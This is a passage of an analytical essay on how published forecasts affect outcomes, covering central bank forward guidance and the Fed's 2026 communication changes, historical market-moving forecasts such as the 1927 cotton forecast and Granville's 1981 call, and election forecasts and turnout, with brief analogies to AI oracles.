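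Baeriswyl and Cornand prefer to give everyone the forecast, but with a different random error added for each person. In theory, this can have exactly the same effect as a smaller audience. For the first group of traders, an added error with a variance of 1.15 would reduce the average squared error to the same 0.097. In the laboratory, adding individual errors reduced the weight on the common hint to 50%. A central bank can do this only roughly, by speaking ambiguously, but an AI oracle could do it precisely because it answers each user separately. Its developers would then have to justify deliberately giving every user a less accurate answer than the oracle could give.

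## What have central banks learned from publishing forecasts?

Central banks forecast inflation, and they set the interest rates that help determine it. When they forecast interest rates, they are predicting their own decisions. Until the 1990s most kept these forecasts private. Over the next twenty years several began to publish charts of the rates they expected years ahead. In 2026 the US Federal Reserve started to move away from this practice.

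### From secrecy to interest-rate paths

In the early 1990s the Fed didn't announce changes in interest rates, as Olson and Wessel recall in *Federal Reserve Communications* (2016). Traders had to work them out from its daily dealings in the money market. In 1994 the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets rates, began issuing statements after its meetings.

Inflation targets gave central banks a reason to publish their forecasts. New Zealand adopted a target around 1990 and Britain in 1992. A change in interest rates takes a year or two to have most of its effect on inflation, so a bank with a target has to act on a forecast. Outsiders can't judge its decisions without seeing that forecast. Some banks later began to publish the interest rates they expected to set as well. New Zealand's central bank did so from 1997, Norway's from 2005 and Sweden's from 2007.

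The Fed followed in 2012 with its "dot plot". Four times a year, up to 19 officials each mark where they think the Fed's interest rate should be at the end of this year and the next few. The committee has no joint forecast. It tried to agree on one in 2012, but officials struggled to do so in the time they had. Each official has a different view of the economy and assumes the Fed will follow the policy he or she prefers, so the middle dot may not describe anybody's plan.

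Interest-rate forecasts have been poor beyond the next few months. Charles Goodhart (of Goodhart's law) and Wen Bin Lim studied New Zealand's published forecasts and found them excellent for the next quarter, reasonable for the one after that, and useless from then on. In December 2021, the median forecast among Fed officials put the Fed's rate at 0.9% at the end of 2022, but it was actually about 4.4%. A central bank can miss by this much without having made a bad decision, since it ought to change its plans when the economy changes, but people who borrowed because of the forecast can still be hurt.

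### What the forecast assumes about interest rates

To forecast inflation, a central bank has to assume something about its own future decisions. Suppose its interest rate is 4%, its inflation target is 2%, and inflation in two years will be 3% if the rate stays there. Each percentage point added to the rate lowers inflation by half a point. Investors expect the bank to raise the rate to 5%, but the bank intends to raise it to 6%.

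| Assumption | Assumed interest rate | Inflation forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant rate | 4% | 3% |
| Market path (what investors expect) | 5% | 2.5% |
| The bank's own path | 6% | 2% |

All three forecasts describe the same economy, and all three are correct given their assumptions.

Until the mid-2000s, the Bank of England and Sweden's Riksbank mainly published forecasts that assumed a constant interest rate. Like the conditional forecast that solved the problem in Woodford's economy, these leave out the bank's response, so nobody can check them afterwards. They are also inconsistent, because they use bond yields and an exchange rate that already reflect investors' belief that the rate will rise to 5%.

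In 2004 the Bank of England began basing its main forecasts on the interest rates that investors expect. An inflation forecast of 2.5%, which is above the bank's target, then suggests that investors expect too small a rise in rates. If they respond by expecting rates to reach 6%, the forecast's assumption no longer holds, which is what the bank wanted. The danger is the circularity that worried Morris and colleagues, since investors' expectations are partly guesses about what the bank intends to do.

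A central bank that publishes its own interest-rate path looks for a fixed point, a path that would bring inflation back to target if people expected it and that the bank would then want to follow. This forecast can come true. But a competent bank's inflation forecast will then nearly always end at the 2% target, for much the same reason that the correct forecast in Woodford's economy was always close to zero. The useful information is in the interest-rate path. Norway's central bank publishes a breakdown of why its path has changed since the previous report.

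People also have to believe the path. If investors kept expecting 5%, long-term borrowing would stay cheaper than the bank assumed, and inflation would probably end up above 2%. Investors didn't believe the path that Sweden's Riksbank published in September 2011. Its rate was 2%, and it forecast a rise to more than 3% over the next three years, but investors expected cuts. The rate reached zero in October 2014.

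The developers of an AI oracle have the same three options. The oracle can answer as if nobody will react, as if people will do what they already plan, or with the effect of its own answer included. In the example, this choice alone moves the forecast from 3% to 2%, so an answer is hard to interpret if readers don't know which assumption it is based on.

### Fan charts and the Bernanke review

In 1996 the Bank of England began publishing its inflation forecast as a *fan chart*, with shaded bands that widen further into the future. In later versions, the darkest band was meant to contain the outcome 30% of the time, and all the bands together 90% of the time. The Bank wanted to discourage people from focusing on a single number. Its committee could also make the fan lopsided if it thought inflation was more likely to turn out above its central forecast than below it.

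The bands were little help when inflation surged. In August 2021 the Bank expected inflation to peak at about 4%, but it reached 11.1% in October 2022. The Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Fed, to review its forecasting. In April 2024 he reported that the Bank's recent errors were no worse than those of other central banks, but that its staff used outdated software and a main model with serious weaknesses.

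Bernanke's twelve recommendations included dropping fan charts, which he thought added little that the Bank couldn't explain more directly, and publishing alternative scenarios. He also wanted the Bank to put less emphasis on the central forecast, because it assumed the market path for interest rates, which the committee might not agree with. He didn't recommend that the Bank publish its own path and left that decision for later.

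The Bank began to change its reports that year. By late 2024 the committee was describing three cases for how quickly inflationary pressure might fade. In May 2025 it published two scenarios, one with weaker demand and one with more persistent inflation. From November 2025 each member explained their vote under their own name.

Scenarios are conditional forecasts about the economy. If a bank also explains how it would respond in each one, readers can adjust their expectations when news arrives, without waiting for a new forecast. Publishing several scenarios weakens the influence of any one forecast, because readers have no single number to converge on. But scenarios are harder to judge afterwards unless the bank gives their probabilities, because a bank that publishes a good, a bad and a middling scenario can usually point to one that came close.

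### Predictions and promises

In 2012 Jeffrey Campbell, Charles Evans, Jonas Fisher and Alejandro Justiniano of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago distinguished two kinds of *forward guidance*, meaning a central bank's statements about its own future interest rates. A *Delphic* statement, named after the Greek oracle at Delphi, predicts what the bank will probably do, given how it expects the economy to develop. An *Odyssean* statement commits the bank to a future policy, and is named after Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't go to the Sirens.

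A commitment is most useful when interest rates are at zero and the bank can't cut them much further. The bank can still encourage spending by promising to keep rates low even after the economy recovers. But once it recovers, the bank will be tempted to raise rates to hold inflation down, so the promise works only if people think the bank will keep it when it no longer wants to. A Delphic statement doesn't require that trust, because the bank can change a forecast without breaking a promise.

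People can read the same announcement as a promise or as a forecast. In August 2011 the Fed said that economic conditions would probably justify very low interest rates until at least the middle of 2013. People who took this as a promise to keep rates low had a reason to borrow and spend, while those who took it as a forecast of a weak economy had a reason to save. Suppose the first group spends 1% more and the second spends 0.5% less. The announcement then raises total spending only if more than a third of people take it as a promise.

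Philippe Andrade and colleagues (2019) found both interpretations among professional forecasters in 2011 and 2012, who agreed that rates would stay low but disagreed about whether this was good or bad news for the economy. Campbell and his co-authors had found a similar problem in earlier data. When Fed statements pointed to unexpectedly high future rates, private forecasters tended to predict lower unemployment, as if they took the statements as good news about the economy rather than a sign that the Fed would restrain it.

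The four economists suggested a clearer promise, to keep rates near zero until unemployment fell below 7% or expected inflation rose above 3%. The Fed adopted a version of this in December 2012, with thresholds of 6.5% and 2.5%. People could then see what conditions would release the Fed from its promise, which they couldn't learn from a calendar date.

The opposite mistake is to treat a prediction as a promise, and central bankers may make it themselves. Nikola Mirkov and Gisle Natvik tested whether the central banks of New Zealand and Norway set rates partly to match the paths they had already published. They found that policymakers seemed constrained by their latest forecasts. If so, this made the forecasts more accurate than the banks' forecasting skill alone would have, and probably left interest rates a little worse suited to the economy.

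An AI oracle has no decisions of its own to announce, so it can only predict. But if a company asks the AI agent that does its buying how much copper it will buy next month, and the agent answers 500 tonnes, the agent can make the answer true by buying 500 tonnes, whether or not the company still needs them. Suppliers who plan around the figure will want it to be a promise, while the company will want the agent to be free to buy a different amount. Prediction and decision are also harder to separate for a system that only answers questions if copies of the same model are acting for many other people, because its forecast of what those people will do is then partly a forecast of its own behaviour.

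### The taper tantrum and Australia's 2024

In the spring of 2013 the Fed was buying $85 billion of bonds a month to hold down long-term interest rates. On 22 May Bernanke, then its chairman, told Congress that the Fed might slow these purchases at one of its next few meetings if the economy kept improving. He and his colleagues stressed that slower purchases didn't mean an earlier rise in the Fed's own interest rate, but investors expected one anyway. The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from about 2% in May to about 3% in early September, and the Indian rupee lost nearly a fifth of its value against the dollar.

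This episode, known as the *taper tantrum*, made the prediction that caused it less accurate. In September the Fed left its purchases unchanged, partly because it feared that higher borrowing costs would slow the economy, and it did not begin reducing them until December. Markets had reacted to a change in the timing of purchases as if the Fed had broken a promise about interest rates, but the Fed kept rates near zero until December 2015.

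Australia's central bank had the reverse problem. During the pandemic, when its interest rate was 0.1%, it committed to not raising the rate until inflation was sustainably within its target range of 2–3%. From February 2021, it also predicted that this condition wouldn't be met until 2024 at the earliest. Many people remembered only the date. Inflation rose much sooner than the bank had expected, so it started raising its rate in May 2022 and had reached 4.35% by November 2023. If a lender passed on the whole increase, the interest on a loan of A$500,000 would have risen by A$21,250 a year.

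In November 2022 the bank's governor, Philip Lowe, apologised to people who had borrowed because of what the bank had said. The bank hadn't broken its promise, since the condition for raising rates had been met early. But it had bought bonds to hold the yield on a government bond maturing in April 2024 at 0.1%, which strengthened the impression that the date was a commitment. It gave up the yield target in November 2021, after investors stopped believing in it and the yield jumped. In its own review, the bank later described the exit as disorderly.

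### Does the Fed tell people about the economy or about itself?

How people respond to a Fed announcement depends on what they learn from it. In standard economic models, an unexpected rise in interest rates should lead forecasters to expect slower growth. Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson (2018) found the opposite. They measured each surprise by how far interest rates moved in the 30 minutes around a Fed announcement, and compared it with the change in private growth forecasts that month. A surprise large enough to raise the one-year bond yield by one percentage point was associated with growth forecasts about one point higher. Actual surprises were much smaller, and so were the changes in forecasts.

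Nakamura and Steinsson's explanation is the *Fed information effect*. People assume the Fed knows something about the economy that they don't, so they treat an unexpected rate rise as evidence that the economy is strong. If so, part of the Fed's effect on the economy comes from what its decisions reveal, and even an ordinary rate rise works as a public forecast.

Michael Bauer and Eric Swanson (2023) offered another explanation. Suppose a strong jobs report comes out early in the month, and forecasters raise their growth forecasts. Two weeks later, the Fed raises rates by more than investors expected because they underestimated how strongly it would respond to the same report. In the monthly data, growth forecasts rise in the same month as the surprise rate increase, although the Fed revealed nothing new about the economy.

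When Bauer and Swanson accounted for economic news that was already public, the puzzling relationship largely disappeared. They also asked the forecasters, and few said they raised their growth forecasts after a surprise rate rise. This makes a large, regular information effect doubtful, though particular announcements could still have one. On this account, investors mainly learn how the Fed will react to economic news. They may learn more about the world from an AI oracle, which could have access to information or analysis that its users lack.

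### Guidance that adds to uncertainty

Central banks usually give guidance to reduce uncertainty, but Michael Ehrmann and colleagues (2019) found that some guidance increases it. They compared several countries and measured how much bond yields reacted to economic news. Yields should react less when people are confident about future interest rates. Guidance generally reduced these reactions, but guidance that named a date in the near future increased them.

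Their explanation resembles the loss of private research described earlier. If investors rely more on the bank, people can learn less from market prices about what others know. A modest improvement in the bank's guidance can therefore leave people more uncertain overall, although a sufficiently precise statement always reduces uncertainty. A vague promise about the next few months may fall in the range where guidance does harm.

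Experiments have also found mixed results. Fatemeh Mokhtarzadeh and Luba Petersen (2021) asked participants to forecast output and inflation in a simulated economy that depended on their forecasts. Publishing a central bank's projections reduced disagreement about output but increased disagreement about inflation. Projections of output and inflation moved participants' forecasts towards those that economic theory recommends. Projections of interest rates had little effect, because participants struggled to work out what those projections implied.

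A central bank might also publish a forecast it doesn't quite believe. Suppose next year's inflation will be 1% plus half of what people expect. People currently expect 4%, but they will move their expectations halfway to whatever the bank forecasts.

| Published forecast | Inflation people expect | Actual inflation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 4% | 3% |
| 2.67% | 3.33% | 2.67% |
| 2% | 3% | 2.5% |
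| 0% | 2% | 2% |

The honest forecast is 2.67% inflation. A central bank with a 2% target can bring this year's inflation closer to the target by forecasting 2%, and can hit it exactly by forecasting zero. But the forecast of zero would be two percentage points too low, and people might not move their expectations halfway to the bank's next forecast.

Steffen Ahrens, Joep Lustenhouwer and Michele Tettamanzi had people forecast inflation in a laboratory economy, where a simulated central bank chose its published projections strategically to bring inflation closer to its target. The projections moved people's expectations, made the economy more stable and greatly reduced the risk of a deflationary spiral after a bad shock. In Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen's experiment, however, people trusted the bank less after large forecast errors, so a bank can't bias its forecasts by much or for long. An experiment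 lasting an hour or two is also weak evidence of what happens when journalists and opposition politicians find out that a central bank has biased its forecasts.

Shading would be difficult to detect at a real central bank. An inflation forecast that always returns to 2% could be a sign of it, but an honest bank should publish the same forecast if it assumes its own interest-rate path and expects to meet its target.

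### The Fed changes course in 2026

Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, became Fed chairman in May 2026. He had long criticised how the Fed communicated, and in 2016 Olson and Wessel listed him among those who found the system chaotic. At his confirmation hearing in April, he told senators "I don't believe in forward guidance". Money and Banking's *Warsh's Communications Dilemma* (2026) opens with that remark.

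At Kevin Warsh's first meeting as chairman, in June, the committee dropped forward guidance from its statement, as Daly reports in *Fed Scraps Forward Guidance Under Chair Kevin Warsh* (2026). The statement had about 130 words instead of the usual 300 to 400, according to American Banker's *Talk less, smile more*. Warsh also declined to submit a projection for the dot plot, so it had 18 dots instead of 19.

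Warsh's colleagues continued to submit their rate projections, with his encouragement, so investors could still see what they expected. *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review* (Saphir, 2026) reported that nine expected to raise rates before the end of the year, eight expected no change and one expected a cut. Warsh joked that they had filled in their projections using pencils with big erasers.

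He also announced five task forces, including one to review the Fed's communications. The Federal Reserve's *Communications* page (2026) lists that task force's leaders as Peter Fisher, a professor at the University of Washington; Arminio Fraga, a former head of Brazil's central bank; and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England. In a 2005 lecture, King compared monetary policy to a goal by the footballer Diego Maradona, who ran almost straight through England's defence because the defenders expected him to swerve. A central bank can leave its interest rate unchanged if people expect it to act when necessary and adjust their behaviour in advance. King was describing a benefit of managing expectations, so his appointment isn't an obvious sign that the Fed will say less.

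Even without formal guidance, investors had come to think a quarter-point rise very likely by the Federal Open Market Committee's September meeting, and the committee did raise its rate, to between 3.75% and 4%. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) attribute the change in investors' expectations partly to inflation data and partly to what the committee's members had said.

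Yields on US government bonds maturing in two to ten years had risen by about 0.35 percentage points since the July meeting, and long-term rates had become somewhat more volatile. The new policy was probably not the only cause, since energy prices were rising, the economy was strong, and companies were borrowing heavily to build AI infrastructure.

In August, Warsh offered investors a standard for action in place of guidance, and he repeated it in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026) for 16 September. The committee had to be confident that underlying inflation was moving to its target "clearly and at sufficient speed". He called this a commitment "to a monetary policy discipline, not to a decision". It describes how the Fed will respond, without predicting what it will do. But the standard contains no numbers apart from the target,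 so outsiders can't easily tell whether inflation is falling fast enough, whereas they could easily tell whether the unemployment threshold of 2012 had been met.

A chairman also can't stop his colleagues from talking. In the two weeks before the October meeting's quiet period, at least five Fed officials suggested that there was no urgency to raise rates again. Warsh, when asked about giving markets hints, replied "We're not in that business", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Fed Chair Warsh says no more market hints as October blackout begins* (2026). The committee then left rates unchanged, so investors who had listened to the five officials were right. Warsh noted in his *Press Conference Opening Statement* of 28 October (2026) that markets had shown "bouts of volatility" since September.

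**Where the review stands.** Warsh originally hoped most of the task forces would finish by the end of 2026, according to Derby's *Fed’s Warsh flags new tasks forces to study Fed operations* (2026). In June he said he wouldn't be surprised to see a new communications framework by the end of the year. The Fed was still publishing projections in September. In October he expected the separate recommendations on the Fed's bond holdings to reach the committee early in 2027, according to Reuters' *Fed's policy committee to weigh balance sheet issues early next year* (2026). The Fed doesn't appear to have announced a new communications framework before its last meeting of the year, on 8 and 9 December.

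Warsh's main objection to guidance is that it locks officials into a plan even when the economy changes. Mahedy (2026), in *Way Too Early Takes on the October FOMC Meeting*, criticises his handling of the review but agrees that officials were "becoming cornered by their publicly released forecasts". Mirkov and Natvik's results for New Zealand and Norway also suggest that published forecasts constrain officials. The Fed's forecasting record is another argument for publishing less. Hoffman (2026), in *The Fed’s forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them*, thinks the dot plot is more trouble than it is worth, and Money and Banking's *The Fed's Five Task Forces* notes that officials' projections followed inflation up instead of anticipating it.

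Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Fed, told American Banker that guidance keeps investors from wildly misjudging where rates are going. He accepts that markets process information well, but thinks the Fed knows far more than investors do about its own intentions. This fits Bauer and Swanson's finding that investors have misjudged how strongly the Fed responds to news. Blinder's point is a good argument for explaining how the Fed would respond to news, but a weaker one for predicting its rate three years ahead, because that rate depends on events the Fed can't foresee either.

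Some critics of the dot plot therefore want the Fed to publish more. Money and Banking recommends showing each official's interest-rate forecast beside their forecasts for inflation, unemployment and growth, so readers can work out how that official would react if the economy changed. It also recommends naming the officials, so people can see whose forecasts were good. But officials may be more reluctant to abandon forecasts that carry their names, which would make Warsh's problem worse.

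*Oh, What a Tangled Web We Weave* (2016) proposed the more modest step of telling the public explicitly that individual projections don't explain the committee's decisions. Robert Hetzel, formerly of the Richmond Fed, would like the Fed to publish its staff forecasts sooner (Koroes, *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency*, 2026). The staff don't vote on interest rates, so readers would have less reason to mistake their forecast for a promise.

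## When have public forecasts moved the outcome, and by how much?

In September 1927, economists at the US Department of Agriculture ended a routine report on cotton with a forecast. If the latest crop estimate was right and prices behaved as they had in the past, "it is likely that prices will decline the next few months". Time magazine reported a near-panic on the cotton exchanges. Prices fell, and Congress blamed the forecast. In 1929, Congress banned federal officials from publishing any prediction of cotton prices. Officials who broke the ban faced up to five years in prison, according to its text, preserved in a note in the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*. The ban stayed in force until 2008.

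### Did the forecast sink cotton?

Congress investigated at length. The House Agriculture Committee's *Agricultural products. Prohibit crop price predictions by Government officials or employees* (1928) records a hearing on a bill that would have covered wheat and other crops too. The Senate Agriculture and Forestry Committee's *Cotton prices* (1928) runs to 1,514 pages.

The timing of the fall is weaker evidence than Congress thought. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Monthly Review of Credit and Business Conditions* (1927), cotton rose from about 17 cents a pound on 1 August to over 23 cents on 8 September, then lost about 3 cents over the rest of the month, or roughly $15 on a 500-pound bale. The price peaked before the forecast came out, so the forecast can't have caused all of the fall.

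The forecast wasn't new either. It began "As was indicated in last month's report", so the department had published the same view in August, and prices had kept rising. Time magazine compared the agriculture secretary, William Jardine, to a man whose nervous friend accuses him of making a noise on purpose.

There was also a good reason for prices to fall. Stine (1928), in *Progress in Price Analysis and an Appraisal of Success in Price Forecasting*, estimated that with 5 million bales left over from the previous year, a crop of 12 million bales would sell for about 25 cents a pound and a crop of 15 million for about 20 cents. By that estimate, the department's September cut of 800,000 bales to its crop estimate would have raised the price by about 1.3 cents a pound, much less than it had risen since the start of August. Stine called that rise a speculative boom and noted that September's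 price was well above the season's average. If the forecast had only frightened traders away from a fair price, mills would have had months to bid the price back up.

Stine worked for the bureau that made the forecast, so he had a reason to play down its influence. Even so, the forecast probably brought forward a fall that was coming anyway, and may have made it more sudden.

The same bureau had recently failed to influence farmers. In 1926 it warned them not to plant more cotton, but they planted another million acres, and by Stine's account the crop was worth $450 million less than the year before. In 1927 the bureau suggested cutting the planted area by 30%. Farmers cut it by 14.6%, and Stine attributes the cut to the low prices they had just received. If farmers had believed the bureau's forecast, their response could have made it wrong, much as in the wheat example, and saved them a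 lot of money.

The ban stopped the department from publishing price forecasts but not from making them. *This Was a High-Powered Instrument That Sent its Projectile to the Vitals* (Townsend, 1987) compares its unpublished forecasts since 1964 with prices on the futures market, where traders agree now on a price for cotton they will deliver later. The two were about equally accurate, and Townsend concluded that publishing the forecasts would have added little to what traders knew. This fits Muth's view that a public forecast has no substantial effect unless it contains inside information. Traders in 1927 had fewer sources, though, so an official forecast may have influenced them more.

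The department resumed its cotton price forecasts in June 2008 in a safer form. It now publishes them at a set time in a monthly report that also covers wheat, corn and other crops. Skelly and MacDonald write in *USDA's Cotton Price Forecasts* that the early forecasts for each season are ranges, with widths based on how far similar past forecasts missed. The middle of the range fell from 65 cents in June to 46 cents in December as the world economy went into recession. The market seems to have led the forecast this time, since the department uses futures prices as an input and its December figure was still 6.8 cents above the price they implied.

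A ban on price forecasts does not cover other official numbers that move prices. *Another Heavy Drop*, a newspaper report from October 1926, describes cotton falling about $1.50 a bale after the government forecast a record crop. Congress allowed crop forecasts to continue, although any trader could use them to forecast prices.

### One bad day on the stock market

On the morning of 6 January 1981, subscribers to Joseph Granville's market newsletter received an issue telling them to "Buy aggressively", The Harvard Crimson reported. The Dow Jones index of American shares closed that day at about 1,004. At 6:30 in the evening, 30 workers in Florida began phoning clients around the world, telling them to sell everything. The next day the Dow fell 23.8 points on record trading of 93.7 million shares. *Abandon all hope* (2016) puts the fall at 2.4%.

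Only several thousand people had paid for the warning, but The Harvard Crimson reports that other investors, including some institutions, joined in as the news spread. Granville is more likely to have moved the market than the cotton economists, because he reversed his advice between morning and evening and the market turned the next day.

The effect didn't last. By late April the Dow had reached 1,024. It then fell to 777 in August 1982, but high interest rates and a recession are a more plausible cause than the phone call 19 months earlier. Granville then missed the long rise in share prices that began that month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How Wall Street Crystal Gazers Fared This Time*.

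On most days when the market moved after a public forecast, other news could also explain the move. In July 1986, the Dow fell by a record number of points just after two well-known analysts told their followers to sell. The Christian Science Monitor also reported that investors were worried about the federal deficit, because the Supreme Court had struck down part of a law meant to balance the budget.

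A forecaster who makes many similar calls gives researchers a better test, because the effects of other news should average out. Joseph Engelberg, Caroline Sasseville and Jared Williams (2012) studied hundreds of shares that Jim Cramer recommended on his American television show *Mad Money*. His recommendations raised prices by between 2% and 3% overnight on average, but the shares lost that gain over the next few months. The overnight rise was bigger when a larger number of wealthy viewers were watching.

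#### The Citrini scenario

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay written as a memo from June 2028. In its scenario, AI has replaced large numbers of office workers, unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 index of American shares has fallen by 38% (Lichtenberg, 2026).

On Monday the Dow lost more than 800 points, or about 1.7%. Small (2026), in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*, reported that IBM fell 13% and that the software companies Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each fell more than 9%. DePorre (2026) called the essay the main reason for the selling, but noted that its authors had said it was not a prediction. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) more cautiously suggested that a piece of fiction might, for the first time, have contributed to an AI-related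 market fall.

Several facts suggest that the essay was not the only cause. Sosnick (2026), in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*, noted with some surprise that the S&P 500 opened roughly flat on Monday and briefly rose, even though the essay had been online since Sunday. Guilfoyle (2026), in *More Than Citrini, Beyond Cybersecurity and What to Do Now*, pointed to other causes, including Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic. Investors were also already nervous. Earlier that month, the AI executive Matt Shumer had published an essay warning office workers about AI. It drew 85 million views, according to Fortune (2026).

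As Small notes, many of the shares that fell belonged to companies named in the essay. This is only weak evidence that the essay caused the falls, because Citrini had picked companies that it thought AI would hurt, and any worrying news about AI would hit those companies hardest. A fairer test would compare them with equally exposed companies that the essay left out.

Even if the essay caused the whole fall, that wouldn't show it could bring about the crisis it describes. One day's losses are small compared with a 38% fall in share prices, and are further still from producing 10.2% unemployment. The episode does show that people may credit a forecast with moving a market even when it gives no probability and its author doesn't claim to believe it.

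### IndyMac and the municipal bond scare

On 26 June 2008, Senator Charles Schumer of New York released a letter to bank regulators warning that IndyMac, a large mortgage lender in California, could fail if the regulators didn't act quickly. Depositors withdrew about $1.3 billion over the next 11 business days, and regulators closed the bank on 11 July. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw IndyMac, said the immediate cause of the failure was a run that began after Schumer released his letter. Schumer replied that the agency should have stopped the bank's reckless lending years earlier.

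Both could be right. The bank had about $19 billion in deposits, so depositors withdrew around 7% of the total. A sound bank can normally borrow that much against its loans, although the theory of bank runs described earlier shows that a run can still make one fail. But IndyMac had been losing money since 2007. On 7 July it announced that regulators no longer considered it well capitalised and that it would stop most new lending and cut more than half its staff. That gave depositors a reason to leave unrelated to the senator.

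The Treasury's inspector general later blamed the failure mainly on IndyMac's risky mortgages, which it often made without properly checking borrowers' incomes. The government's deposit insurer eventually expected to lose more than $10 billion. Withdrawals of $1.3 billion can't turn good loans into bad ones on that scale, though falling house prices in the months after the closure increased the loss. Biggs's test asks what would have happened if people had believed something else. By that test, the letter probably changed the date of IndyMac's failure by weeks or months. It might have mattered more if a buyer had been about to rescue the bank.

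In December 2010, Meredith Whitney, a bank analyst famous for an early warning about Citigroup, predicted 50 to 100 sizeable defaults by American cities, counties and other local borrowers. She said on the television programme *60 Minutes* that the defaults would total hundreds of billions of dollars. Investors pulled tens of billions of dollars out of municipal bond funds over the following months, and bond prices fell.

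Again, the forecaster wasn't the only cause. Whitney may have prolonged the selling, but investors had begun leaving these funds in November, before her forecast. Interest rates were also rising generally, and local governments were rushing to issue bonds before a federal subsidy expired at the end of the year.

The predicted defaults did not happen. The largest municipal bankruptcy of 2011, in Jefferson County, Alabama, involved about $4 billion of debt and resulted from a sewer project that had been in trouble for years. An investor who held a broad range of municipal bonds throughout 2011 earned more than 10%.

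Whitney's forecast could move bond prices without causing defaults because a city doesn't have to repay its bonds when investors sell them. If it has borrowed for 20 years at a fixed rate, it pays the same interest whoever owns the bonds and whatever their price. Only new borrowing becomes more expensive. A bank, by contrast, has promised to return deposits on demand, so its customers' fear can hurt it within days. Whitney's forecast had a large immediate effect on bond prices but almost no effect on the defaults she had predicted.

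### A formula that traders used

Most of these price moves faded within months, but the sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes one that lasted about ten years, in work with Yuval Millo (2003) and in his book *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006). The prediction behind it was a formula for the price of stock options, which the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973.

An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price until a certain date. The formula calculates the option's price from the share's current price, the fixed price, the time left, the interest rate and the share's volatility (how much its price moves). Traders can look up everything except the volatility. For an option to buy a $100 share for $100 within three months, ignoring interest, the formula gives about $4 if volatility is 20% a year and about $6 if it is 30%.

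A trader who sees an option selling for $6 can use the formula to work backwards to a volatility of 30%. Options on the same share with different fixed prices should give the same volatility. If they don't, market prices aren't following the formula.

A new options exchange opened in Chicago in April 1973. By MacKenzie's account, prices there often differed from those given by the Black-Scholes formula by 30% or 40% in the first months, but by the late 1970s the typical gap was around 2%. Traders helped to close the gap by using sheets of calculated prices, which Fischer Black sold them and they carried onto the trading floor. They bought options priced below the sheet and sold ones priced above it, which pushed prices towards the sheet.

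But the formula might also have become more accurate for reasons unrelated to its popularity. It assumes that people can trade continuously, at no cost, and borrow freely. Those assumptions were far from true in 1973, but trading and borrowing became easier over the decade. MacKenzie accepts that this explains part of the improvement in accuracy. The formula was itself partly responsible for the easier conditions, because regulators and exchanges found options more respectable once economists had a theory of them.

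On 19 October 1987, the Dow fell 22.6% in a day. Under the formula, a fall that large should practically never happen. Ever since, options that protect against a large market fall have cost more than the formula implies, so it fails the test that uses options with different fixed prices.

MacKenzie suspects that the same theory helped break the pattern it had created. Large investors had been protecting $60–90 billion of shares with *portfolio insurance*, a technique derived from option theory that requires selling as prices fall. On 19 October they all needed to sell at once, which drove prices down further. Richard Roll (1988) offered evidence against this explanation. He found that 19 of the 23 national stock markets he studied fell by more than 20% that month, although few of those countries made much use of such techniques.

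The formula probably affected prices for longer than Granville's warning did because traders could profit from it every day. A trader who sold an overpriced option made money when its price fell, whether or not anyone else had seen the sheet that morning. Granville's followers had nothing more to do once they had sold.

### Election forecasts and turnout

An election forecast can defeat itself if the favourite's supporters decide that she doesn't need their votes. Before the 2016 American presidential election, prominent forecasts gave Hillary Clinton between a 71% and a 99% chance of winning. She lost Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by a combined total of about 78,000 votes, or 1.2% of the votes she received there. If that many more of her supporters had turned out in those states, she would have won the election.

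Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes (2020) asked whether the way forecasters express a lead makes people overconfident. A candidate who is expected to get 52% of the vote, with a typical error of 2.5 points, has about a 79% chance of winning. Both numbers describe the same race, but 79% sounds much safer. In their first experiment, with about 4,000 Americans, people who saw a probability of winning were more certain about the result than people who saw the expected share of the vote, and many confused the two.

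Their second experiment was a game with about 1,200 players. Each player belonged to a side, earned money if that side won and had to pay a little to vote. When players saw probabilities, they voted less often as the odds became more lopsided, but seeing expected vote shares had no detectable effect. The three authors also found, in surveys about real elections, that people who expected one candidate to win easily were about three percentage points less likely to report voting. This difference doesn't establish causation, since people who care less about politics may both expect an easy win and stay at home.

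Alan Gerber and colleagues (2020) tested turnout in real elections, where voting can mean queuing at a polling station rather than paying a few cents in an online game. Before the 2010 elections for state governors, they randomly assigned voters to see polls that suggested either a close race or a comfortable lead. The polls changed voters' beliefs about how close the race was, but not whether they voted. A much larger experiment in 2014 also found little effect on turnout.

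A French reform provides evidence that exit polls can have a large effect. People in some of France's western overseas territories used to vote after exit polls from the mainland had revealed who had won, but from 2007 they voted a day earlier. Rebecca Morton and colleagues (2015) compared turnout before and after the change and estimated that knowing the exit polls had lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points. They also found that the polls made people who did vote more likely to choose the winner.

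These findings are compatible if people respond to near-certainty and mostly ignore moderate odds. An exit poll leaves almost no doubt about who will win, whereas the voters Gerber and colleagues studied still faced a competitive race. The French case also shows how a forecast can lower turnout and still come true. The expected winner's supporters may stay at home, but the bandwagon effect shifts votes toward that candidate. Nobody has shown which effect was stronger in 2016, so the direct evidence that forecasts lower turnout is much better than the evidence that they make the predicted winner lose.

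### Giving households forecasts at random

Christopher Roth and Johannes Wohlfart (2020) ran an experiment to test whether economic forecasts change behaviour. They surveyed a representative sample of about 1,100 Americans in full-time work and randomly assigned each person to see one of two real professional forecasts of the risk of a recession. Half saw an optimistic forecaster's figure of 5%, and half saw a pessimist's 35%.

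People who saw the higher figure became gloomier about the economy and their own prospects. Those with more to fear from a recession came to think they were more likely to lose their jobs. People whose outlook worsened planned to spend less. Roth and Wohlfart surveyed them again two weeks later and found that the forecasts had also affected who bought shares. Roth and Wohlfart assigned the forecasts at random, so the differences between the groups must come from the forecasts.

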